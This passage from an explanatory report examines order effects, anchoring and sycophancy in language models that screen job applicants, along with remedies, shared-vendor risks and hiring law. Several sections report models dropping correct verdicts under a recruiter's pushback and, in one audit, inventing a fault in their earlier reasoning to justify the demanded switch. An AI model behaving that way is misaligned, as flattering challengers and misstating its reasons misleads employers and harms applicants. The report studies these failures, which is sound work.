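Swapping the candidates' order can also make a random choice look like a firm preference. If two candidates are so close that the model picks one at random each time, the same person will still win in both orders half the time. More runs would show that the model has no preference, but the hospital would still need another way to decide whom to interview.

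### Is averaging a reliable correction?

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin and colleagues warn that position effects "cannot be reliably corrected by averaging or randomizing presentation". This is clearly true at temperature zero if the model always picks the first candidate, since averaging the two orders then gives 50–50 whatever the model would otherwise prefer. Showing each pair once in a random order is worse for the individual applicant, who gets either the favored position or the other one. However, the remedy they propose, many runs at a higher temperature, also combines results from both orders. Their warning therefore applies most strongly to averaging a few nearly identical verdicts.

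*Utility Engineering* (2025) is more favourable to averaging the answers from both orders. It fitted a statistical description of a model's preferences to some of the model's choices, then used it to predict others. The predictions were markedly better with averaging. The paper concludes that models can express indifference by always choosing "A" or always choosing "B" when they have to pick one. It also found that order effects became rarer as models grew larger.

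*Utility Engineering* treats a 50–50 result as indifference, but Yin and colleagues found a hidden preference in 8 of their 12 colour pairs and report similar results for résumés. Averaging can therefore be a good guide to a model's overall preferences and still miss a preference in a particular pair.

A method that predicts a model's choices doesn't necessarily improve them. The PINE experiments can be used to check this because the better answer was known. On reasoning questions, averaging over the orders gave an accuracy of 69.0% for Llama 3 8B and 58.2% for Qwen 1.5 7B. The midpoints between the accuracies for the two fixed orders were 73.2% and 58.2%, so averaging made neither model more accurate than its midpoint. On the full benchmark, the averaged results were within about a percentage point of the midpoints.

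There is some evidence that correcting for position bias brings a model's verdicts closer to human judgements. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found this in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, with ChatGPT as the judge. Without the correction, changing the order of the answers could make Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions. That judge is now very old, and such a large bias left plenty of room for improvement.

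Averaging the two orders doesn't reduce biases that are the same in both, such as a preference for longer texts. When Zarei and colleagues held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer summary's share of wins fell from about 74% to 57%. A word limit would be the equivalent for job applications.

### How much does an anchor contribute?

The cause of anchoring is harder to identify. *Anchors in the Machine* measured how a number in the prompt changes a model's output probabilities, using questions modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment. Each prompt contained a scene, a comparison question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor number. The study tested six small, old models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B.

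For each prompt, the paper calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and used these probabilities to find the average estimate. It then compared the averages for a low anchor and a high one, such as 10 and 65. Estimates usually moved towards the anchor. The typical difference between the two averages was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 in the original human experiment, but the human figure comes from a single question.

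The study also estimated the anchor's own contribution with a Banzhaf value, a measure from the mathematics of voting. The other three parts of the prompt can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. For each combination S, the study added the anchor and recorded the change in the logarithm of an answer's probability:

anchor's contribution = ⅛ Σ [log P(answer | S with anchor) − log P(answer | S)]

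It averaged this over all 101 answers, then compared the high anchor with the low one. A difference of 0.69 means the high anchor's contribution multiplied the probabilities by about twice as much as the low anchor's did.

The two measures did not always agree. In GPT-Neo-125M, estimates often rose with the anchor while the anchor's measured contribution fell. The anchor must still have caused the rise, because the two prompts differed only in the anchor number. An anchor could make high answers more likely and low answers less likely by the same amount on the logarithmic scale, which would shift the estimate but leave the average contribution at zero, so the change in the estimate is more useful to an employer. Neither measure shows which calculations inside the model produce the effect.

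### Removing an old score or telling the model to ignore it

An instruction to ignore "Prior score: 2.5" leaves the number in the prompt, where attention can still use it. The instruction works only if the model applies it to that number and keeps the number from influencing any later calculation. If the hospital deletes the line and starts a new conversation, the number isn't part of the calculation.

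Kapetanovic and colleagues' condition with no history amounts to deleting the old score, and it avoided the effects that their warning left behind.

A new conversation helps only if the old verdict doesn't reach the model some other way. A memory feature might restore it, or a summary from an earlier stage might describe Joan as "borderline". Starting over also discards any useful information in the old score. To keep that information, the hospital could have the model judge the current file first, then have a person or a fixed formula combine the two scores. A formula would set the exact weight of the old score, which a prompt cannot do.

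### Where does sycophancy come from?

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests and good responses. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Many researchers have blamed this last stage for sycophancy, because the people marking the responses may prefer answers that agree with them.

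*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation on three open model families whose developers had released a version from each training stage. In one of its three tests, which resembles a recruiter's challenge, the models answered questions on mathematics and medicine, then faced four increasingly forceful rebuttals, from a simple contradiction to a citation. The table shows how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

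| Model | Pre-training | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

All three models changed their answers under pushback most often before any instruction or preference training. Preference training then made two of them more resistant and one less resistant. However, a model with only pre-training isn't built for conversation, so some of its changed answers may reflect general instability rather than deference to the user.

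In the other two tests, which measured agreement with users' opinions and flattering personal advice, most of the increase came during instruction tuning. In SmolLM3, for example, agreement with opinions rose from 71.4% to 91.8% and then stayed level. Over all nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised sycophancy in four, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished agreeing with the user from disagreeing. They then measured how strongly the training data activated it. The datasets that activated it most all came from instruction tuning, which also used far more data than preference training. Yang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove those datasets caused the behaviour.

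In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a model to grade how far each response endorsed the user's claims in three large datasets of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment.

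Much of this preference was reasonable, because the gap was often largest when the user's claim was valid. But for invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Training a model on one dataset could therefore teach it something quite different from training it on the other.

These findings weaken the idea that preference data is the main cause of sycophancy, but preference data may still contribute. Sharma and others, whom Yang and colleagues cite, found that people often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. Training could amplify even a weak preference for such answers in the data if it rewarded them strongly. Yang and colleagues also tested only models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the developers of the leading commercial models may use different data and methods.

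Bhattacharjee and colleagues identify two other sources of inappropriate agreement. When they trained a small Llama model with an automated judge whose rubric emphasised qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, its rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than that of a model trained with the opposite emphasis. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate by 6.97 points.

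The hospital can't retrain a commercial model, but it can control that last source. The software can leave the recruiter's profile and past chats out of the conversation where the model judges applicants. It can also settle disputes with the side-by-side comparison that Kim and Khashabi tested.

### Must the judge find an error before changing its verdict?

Another possible remedy is structured revision, in which the model may change a verdict only after identifying a specific error in it. For example, the model would keep its verdict on Joan if the finance director merely disagreed, but could revise it if the recruiter showed that the model had attributed a predecessor's late reports to her.

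The challenge experiments by Dutta and Moharir and by Kim and Khashabi did not impose this rule, so they can't show whether it works. The closest evidence is from Zarei and colleagues, who had judges analyze each criterion in writing before choosing and allowed ties. Together, these two changes reduced disagreement between the two orders. But nobody challenged those verdicts, and an analysis written before a first decision may work differently from one written under pressure to change that decision.

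The main weakness of requiring a model to explain why it changed a decision is that it can invent an error in its earlier reasoning. In the audit by Roy and colleagues, the model cited a new fault in its reasoning every time it switched to the decision demanded. A rule that asks only for an explanation would have accepted all of these changes. A stronger rule would require the model to quote the line it misread or the new evidence it relies on, and a person or separate software would then check the quotation against the file.

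The rule could also block good corrections. Suppose 80 of 100 verdicts are right and a recruiter challenges all of them. At the rates in Dutta and Moharir's first test, the judge would abandon 45% of the right verdicts and correct 54% of the wrong ones, leaving about 55 right. If the rule cut those rates to 10% and 30%, 78 would be right, still slightly fewer than the 80 if the judge ignored every challenge. A fair test would include both valid and baseless objections, and count both the mistakes and the good corrections the rule prevents.

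### Comparing the remedies

Deleting irrelevant scores and assigning labels at random are cheap enough for any employer to adopt. The other remedies involve larger trade-offs.

| Remedy | Effect addressed | Evidence | Cost | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap and average | Position | Better predictions of a model's choices in *Utility Engineering*; no gain in accuracy in the PINE experiments | At least twice as many requests | Can hide a preference at temperature zero; unequal bonuses remain; close calls stay close |
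| Random labels | Preference for a letter | Shuffling revealed the pull of "A" in ChatGLM3-6B | Almost none | Position bias remains; little effect in models with no label bias |
| PINE | Order of separate files | Same output in any order; average accuracy 3.6 points above halfway | About 2 times the running time for pairs, 8 times for 20 files; open model | Lower accuracy for Qwen 1.5 72B; order within a file still matters |
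| L3TR | Position and labels in lists | Gap between best and worst places of 0.014, against 0.208 | Training, open model and past hiring data | Tested against random candidates; may copy recruiters' prejudices |
| Tie option with written analysis | Forced choices | 44% to 65% less disagreement between orders in Zarei and colleagues' test | Longer answers | Many ties, so no full ranking |
| Delete old scores and start a new conversation | Anchoring | Takes the number out of the calculation | Some preparation of each prompt | Loses useful history; memory or summaries can bring the score back |
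| Warning to ignore old scores | Anchoring | Recovered over half of the accuracy GPT-4.1 lost to wrong labels | One or two sentences | Numerical scores still fell |
| Side-by-side review in a new conversation | Challenges | Best balance of corrections and lost right answers in Kim and Khashabi's test | One more request | Models still abandoned 31.1% of right answers |
| Name an error before revising | Challenges | Indirect only | Longer answers and a check of each quotation | Models can invent errors; may block valid corrections |

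## What do these effects mean for selecting people?

Whether a swap test or a shuffled list would help Joan Pritchard depends on what kind of software screens her application. Many employers use scoring algorithms that are older than chatbots and score each application separately, so coming first can't raise an applicant's score.

### Who uses language models for selection?

A common claim is that about 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) takes this figure from a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and Accenture. That report predates ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, so the figure doesn't measure how many employers now use language models. Stanford HAI's summary of the same research for general readers, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives the same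 percentage for "AI screening tools", a term that covers both language models and other screening algorithms.

The vendor in that research, pymetrics, is an example of the older kind. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. The same game data always produce the same score, with no prompt to reword and no conversation in which to dispute the result.

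There are no good figures on how often language models are used to select people. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use general-purpose models without adapting them, and they cite anecdotal evidence that some recruiters use such models without their employer's approval. They say business secrecy makes reliable statistics hard to get. The available figures don't cover universities or research funders. Experiments on essay marking and peer review show how models handle those tasks, but not how often universities or funders let a model decide.

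### Can a model pick the better résumé?

In February 2026, Castleman and colleagues published a test of nine models on résumés with a known order of merit. They started from 186 job descriptions on the recruitment platform Greenhouse. For each job, they had two models write a baseline résumé, then weaker and stronger versions that differed by one, two or three qualifications. Roy and colleagues later varied résumés in a similar way. In each comparison, the model being tested saw two résumés in random order and could choose one or abstain.

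The table shows how often six of the models chose the better-qualified candidate, averaged over the two models that wrote the résumés.

| Model | One difference | Two differences | Three differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0% | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 69.5% | 88.5% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 75.5% | 77.0% |
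| GPT-4o-mini | 54.5% | 82.0% | 91.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4's overall average was 96%, the highest of the nine. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

For both the typical model and Claude Sonnet 4, 93% of errors were abstentions, and only 7% were the more serious error of choosing the weaker candidate. If that split also holds for pairs with one difference, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the weaker candidate in fewer than one of every 100 such pairs and abstain in about nine. But an employer who has to choose someone would still need to settle those nine, and using a coin toss or the order of the list would select the weaker candidate in about half of them.

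Models chose correctly less often on real résumés from a Reddit forum than on artificial ones, by an average of nine percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 97% on artificial software engineering résumés to 92% on real ones. It also chose a winner in 18% of pairs of equally qualified real candidates, while Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. Models sometimes justified such choices with "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same.

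Because the order was random, these percentages average over both positions and could hide an order effect. The test also treats a candidate with an extra listed qualification as the better one. This is reasonable for checking whether a model has read the résumé, but it doesn't show who would do the job better.

### Why order matters most near a cut-off

An order effect changes someone's prospects only if it moves them across the line between selection and rejection. Suppose the hospital ranks its forty applicants and takes the top four to a final comparison, and that order can reverse two people only if they are within two places of each other. There are 77 such pairs, but only three include one person above the line and one below it: third and fifth, fourth and fifth, and fourth and sixth. Reversing any of the other 74 pairs, such as the ninth and tenth applicants, doesn't change who reaches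 the final comparison.

So a flip rate over all possible pairs is a poor measure of how many decisions would change. The hospital should test the applicants on either side of its cut-off.

The number of people near the cut-off grows with the number of applicants. Positions in the pymetrics data received an average of 2,404 applications each. Even if an irrelevant change can affect only the 1% of applicants closest to the cut-off, that is about 24 people per position.

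### One hundred close pairs

Suppose an employer has 100 interview places and, for each one, two applicants who are hard to choose between. A language model has a 30% flip rate on these pairs, measured over enough repeated runs to rule out noise. It picks the same person in either order in 70 pairs, whoever comes first in 24, and whoever comes second in the other six.

Suppose also that one person in each pair is slightly better and that the model picks that person in 56 of the 70 stable pairs. The employer could list applicants by upload time, list them at random, or run the model on both orders and send the pairs where its choices disagree to a human reviewer.

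| Procedure | Model requests | Order-dependent places won by the earlier applicant | Better candidate chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| By upload time | 100 | 24 of 30 | 71 |
| At random | 100 | 15 of 30, on average | 71 |
| Both orders, then a person | 200 | Depends on the reviewer | 77, if the reviewer is right 70% of the time |

Listing candidates by upload time rewards people for applying early, and someone who always applies late because of shift work or slow internet would repeatedly lose out. Random listing removes that advantage with no drawback, but it doesn't make the choices more accurate unless early applicants tend to be weaker. Otherwise, the model chooses the better candidate in about half of the 30 order-dependent pairs under either method, for a total of 56 + 15 = 71 correct choices.

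With both orders, the employer gets 56 + 30h pairs right, where h is the share of disputed pairs the reviewer gets right. A reviewer who does no better than a coin toss adds nothing to accuracy. This is a real possibility, because the pairs that are hardest for the model may also be hard for a person. Still, the employer knows which 30 decisions are doubtful and can review only those. At 20 minutes a pair, that takes 10 hours, compared with more than 33 for all 100.

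This procedure misses the 14 stable pairs in which the model picks the weaker candidate both times. To find out whether such errors are common, the employer would also have to send the reviewer some of the stable pairs.

### One vendor and 156 employers

These calculations treat each employer separately, but many employers buy from the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. They did not test order effects, which could not arise between applicants because pymetrics scored each one separately.

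Across all positions combined, Black applicants received recommendations 52.5% of the time and White applicants 58.3%, a ratio of 0.90. US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but they apply to individual jobs. When positions were analyzed separately, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a gap too large to attribute to chance. In the paper, 30.7% of Black applicants applied to such positions, and 26% of Black applicants' applications went to them. Stanford HAI gives the 26% as the share of applicants.

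Rejections also tended to fall on the same people. Among applicants who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If every position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because rejection rates vary between positions, but the researchers' baseline accounts for that variation and is also well below the observed figures.

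Some of this overlap would occur even with excellent judges, because several independent employers should all reject a weak applicant. The researchers had no measure of applicants' quality, so they couldn't tell how much of the overlap was deserved. They compared it with results from the 83,000 fictional applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent to 108 large US companies, where rejections matched the pattern expected from independent decisions. But Kline and colleagues had designed those applications to be equally appealing, so differences in quality gave companies little reason to all reject the same applicant. The comparison therefore can't show that sharing a vendor caused the overlap.

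The clearest evidence of a shared judgement is that employers sometimes used the same model. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one company, and someone who applied to two companies using the same model would get the same score at both. Pymetrics also stored game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant throughout that time.

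A language model shared by several employers could give them all the same arbitrary verdict. Suppose a model would score Joan above the cut-off in half of its runs and below it in the other half. If ten employers each run the model separately, the chance that all ten reject her is 1 in 1,024. If a vendor runs it once and sends them all the same score, the chance is 1 in 2. She can expect five recommendations on average in either case, but when the score is shared, one unlucky run can lead all ten employers to reject her. The same could happen if the vendor always lists applicants in the same order.

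Switching vendors may not help. Bommasani and colleagues note that models from different companies can share training data or an underlying model and so reject the same people. Applying more widely helps to some extent. When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant got recommendations from at least 52 models. But in a more realistic simulation, applicants needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with the 10 expected if the decisions were independent.

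### Do any laws require a consistency test?

The main US rules on hiring software address differences between groups, not whether one applicant would get the same result twice. New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that replace or substantially assist an employer's judgement. Employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

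The audit rule, as published by American Legal Publishing, requires a selection rate and an impact ratio for each group. The impact ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The rule doesn't require the audit to check whether the tool selects qualified people. A comment on the draft rule, published by New York City, objected that an audit has to consider validity to assess bias properly.

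A model could pass this bias audit while choosing on order alone. If it always picked the first of two résumés from a shuffled list, it would select every group at about the same rate, so all the impact ratios would be close to 1. A swap test would reveal this problem, but a model that consistently favoured one group could pass the swap test and fail the audit.

Enforcement has been weak even for what the law does cover. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. When the auditors tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the agency. Hoodline (2026) reports that the agency received only two complaints during that period. Most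 applicants had no way of knowing how a tool had treated them, and some complaints might not have reached the agency, so the low number doesn't show that applicants were satisfied.

The agency agreed to most of the recommendations, and a bill from May 2026 would set up a city office with its own complaint portal. Neither change would add a consistency test to the law.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a swap test. It classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, and Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. The Act doesn't prescribe a swap test or set a maximum flip rate. Whether an order effect would breach Article 15 may depend on technical standards, which have been delayed.

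Amendments now in force have delayed these EU rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, giving employers more time to prepare, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A tool already on the market by then will be subject to the rules only if its maker substantially modifies it later, though tools for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendments also make it easier to process sensitive personal data to look for bias, but they don't require anyone to do so.

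Colorado has moved away from testing. Its 2024 law would have required risk management programmes and impact assessments, as Proskauer describes, and imposed a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law, which drops that duty and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the new focus as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. Those records could help an applicant show that a verdict had changed for no good reason, but the employer doesn't have to look for such changes. Illinois's HB 3773, covered in Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, so it too concerns group outcomes.

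The main federal case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which job applicants say that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them by race, age and disability. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court accepted that Workday could count as its customers' "agent", because the customers had plausibly handed it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. According to HR Dive, the court gave preliminary approval in 2025 for a nationwide collective action over age discrimination.

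In June 2026, the judge also let claims under California's employment law go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, point out that this law can make a vendor directly liable for its own conduct, even when the applicant lives in another state. In July, the judge refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). These rulings did not decide whether the tools discriminated.

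A rejection caused only by list position would not support a claim of this kind. The applicant would have to connect the order to a protected trait, for example by showing that an alphabetical list put one ethnic group at the bottom. But if a tool disadvantages a group, the employer generally has to show under US law that the tool is job-related, and that would be hard if its verdicts changed with the order of the files. A 2025 executive order has put this area of federal law under review, and Bommasani and colleagues say its effect is still unclear.

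### Are human recruiters any better?

The best argument for using models is that people are inconsistent too, and their inconsistency is harder to measure and correct. In real interviews, candidates were rated lower after a strong predecessor, even by experienced interviewers. An employer can rerun a model with two candidates in the opposite order, but an interviewer can't forget them and meet them again.

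The pymetrics simulation produced almost 465,000 decisions on the same 939 people, which no group of recruiters could have done. Because the evaluations are repeatable, an applicant can get the same bad score again and again, but researchers can also detect it.

Models may also be more accurate than people at checking a list of requirements. The specialists in the audit by Roy and colleagues agreed with the intended order of the résumés 79.6% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 96% of the time in a separate test. But the two tests used different résumés, and specialists who disagreed may have had good reasons that the test design didn't account for.

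Employers who don't use software may not read every application carefully either. Reading 2,404 applications at three minutes each takes about 120 hours, and Stanford HAI says companies now get nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022. An employer might read only the first few hundred, so the order of applications would still affect who is considered.

One argument against using these models to select people is that cheap testing helps only if someone does it. New York requires a fairly simple audit, but its own agency missed most of the problems in the audits it reviewed. Employers often can't test a vendor's tool properly because they don't know which model or prompt it uses, and results can go out of date when the vendor changes either one. Castleman and colleagues argue that without minimum standards or open test data, customers can't judge how reliable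 a product is.

Human mistakes also vary more between employers, while a model that several employers share repeats the same mistakes at each of them. The model could therefore make fewer mistakes than the average recruiter and still leave some applicants worse off, because most of its mistakes would affect the same people.

The case for using models is strongest for screening many applicants with clear differences, because models are most accurate there and people have the least time for each applicant. It is much weaker for choosing between the last few candidates, where small differences and order effects matter most and a person has time to read every file.

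### What if the reviewer sees the score first?

Many employers would answer these objections by having a person make the final decision. How much this helps depends on whether the person forms an opinion before or after seeing the model's.

Suppose a model picks the weaker candidate in 20 of 100 pairs, and a reviewer working alone would also be wrong 20% of the time, independently of the model. If the reviewer decides before seeing the model's choice, they will disagree with 16 of its 20 mistakes. If they see the model's choice first and accept it half the time without judging the candidates themselves, they will disagree with only eight.

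Independent review takes extra work because the reviewer will also dispute 16 of the model's 80 correct choices, leaving 32 pairs in all for someone to settle. It works less well if the model and the reviewer make the same mistakes, for example by overrating candidates with polished résumés.

Evidence on how recruiters respond to recommendations is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which following an algorithm's advice led to better hires, and other research in which people made more discriminatory choices with algorithmic recommendations than without them. Recruiters don't always follow a ranking. In one study of smaller applicant pools, they shortlisted people from the bottom half 18% to 31% of the time. But a 2025 experiment cited by Castleman and colleagues found that biased recommendations from language models changed people's hiring decisions.

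In the 30 disputed pairs from the earlier example, the model's first verdict favoured whichever candidate came first, so a reviewer who saw only that verdict and leaned towards it could bring back the order effect. The employer should hide both verdicts until the reviewer has recorded a choice and a reason. It should also vary which file the reviewer reads first, since order affects people's judgements too.

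When thousands of people apply, most may get no meaningful review. Bommasani and colleagues think an employer is very unlikely to consider anyone pymetrics does not recommend. A person who reviews only the recommended applicants can correct a mistaken acceptance but never sees a mistaken rejection. The employer could fix this by having the reviewer also assess some randomly chosen rejected applicants, without marking them as rejected.

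Human review in name only can reduce outside scrutiny. New York's law applies when an employer relies on a tool alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. An employer whose recruiters nearly always follow the tool's score could therefore say that people make the decisions and skip the bias audit.
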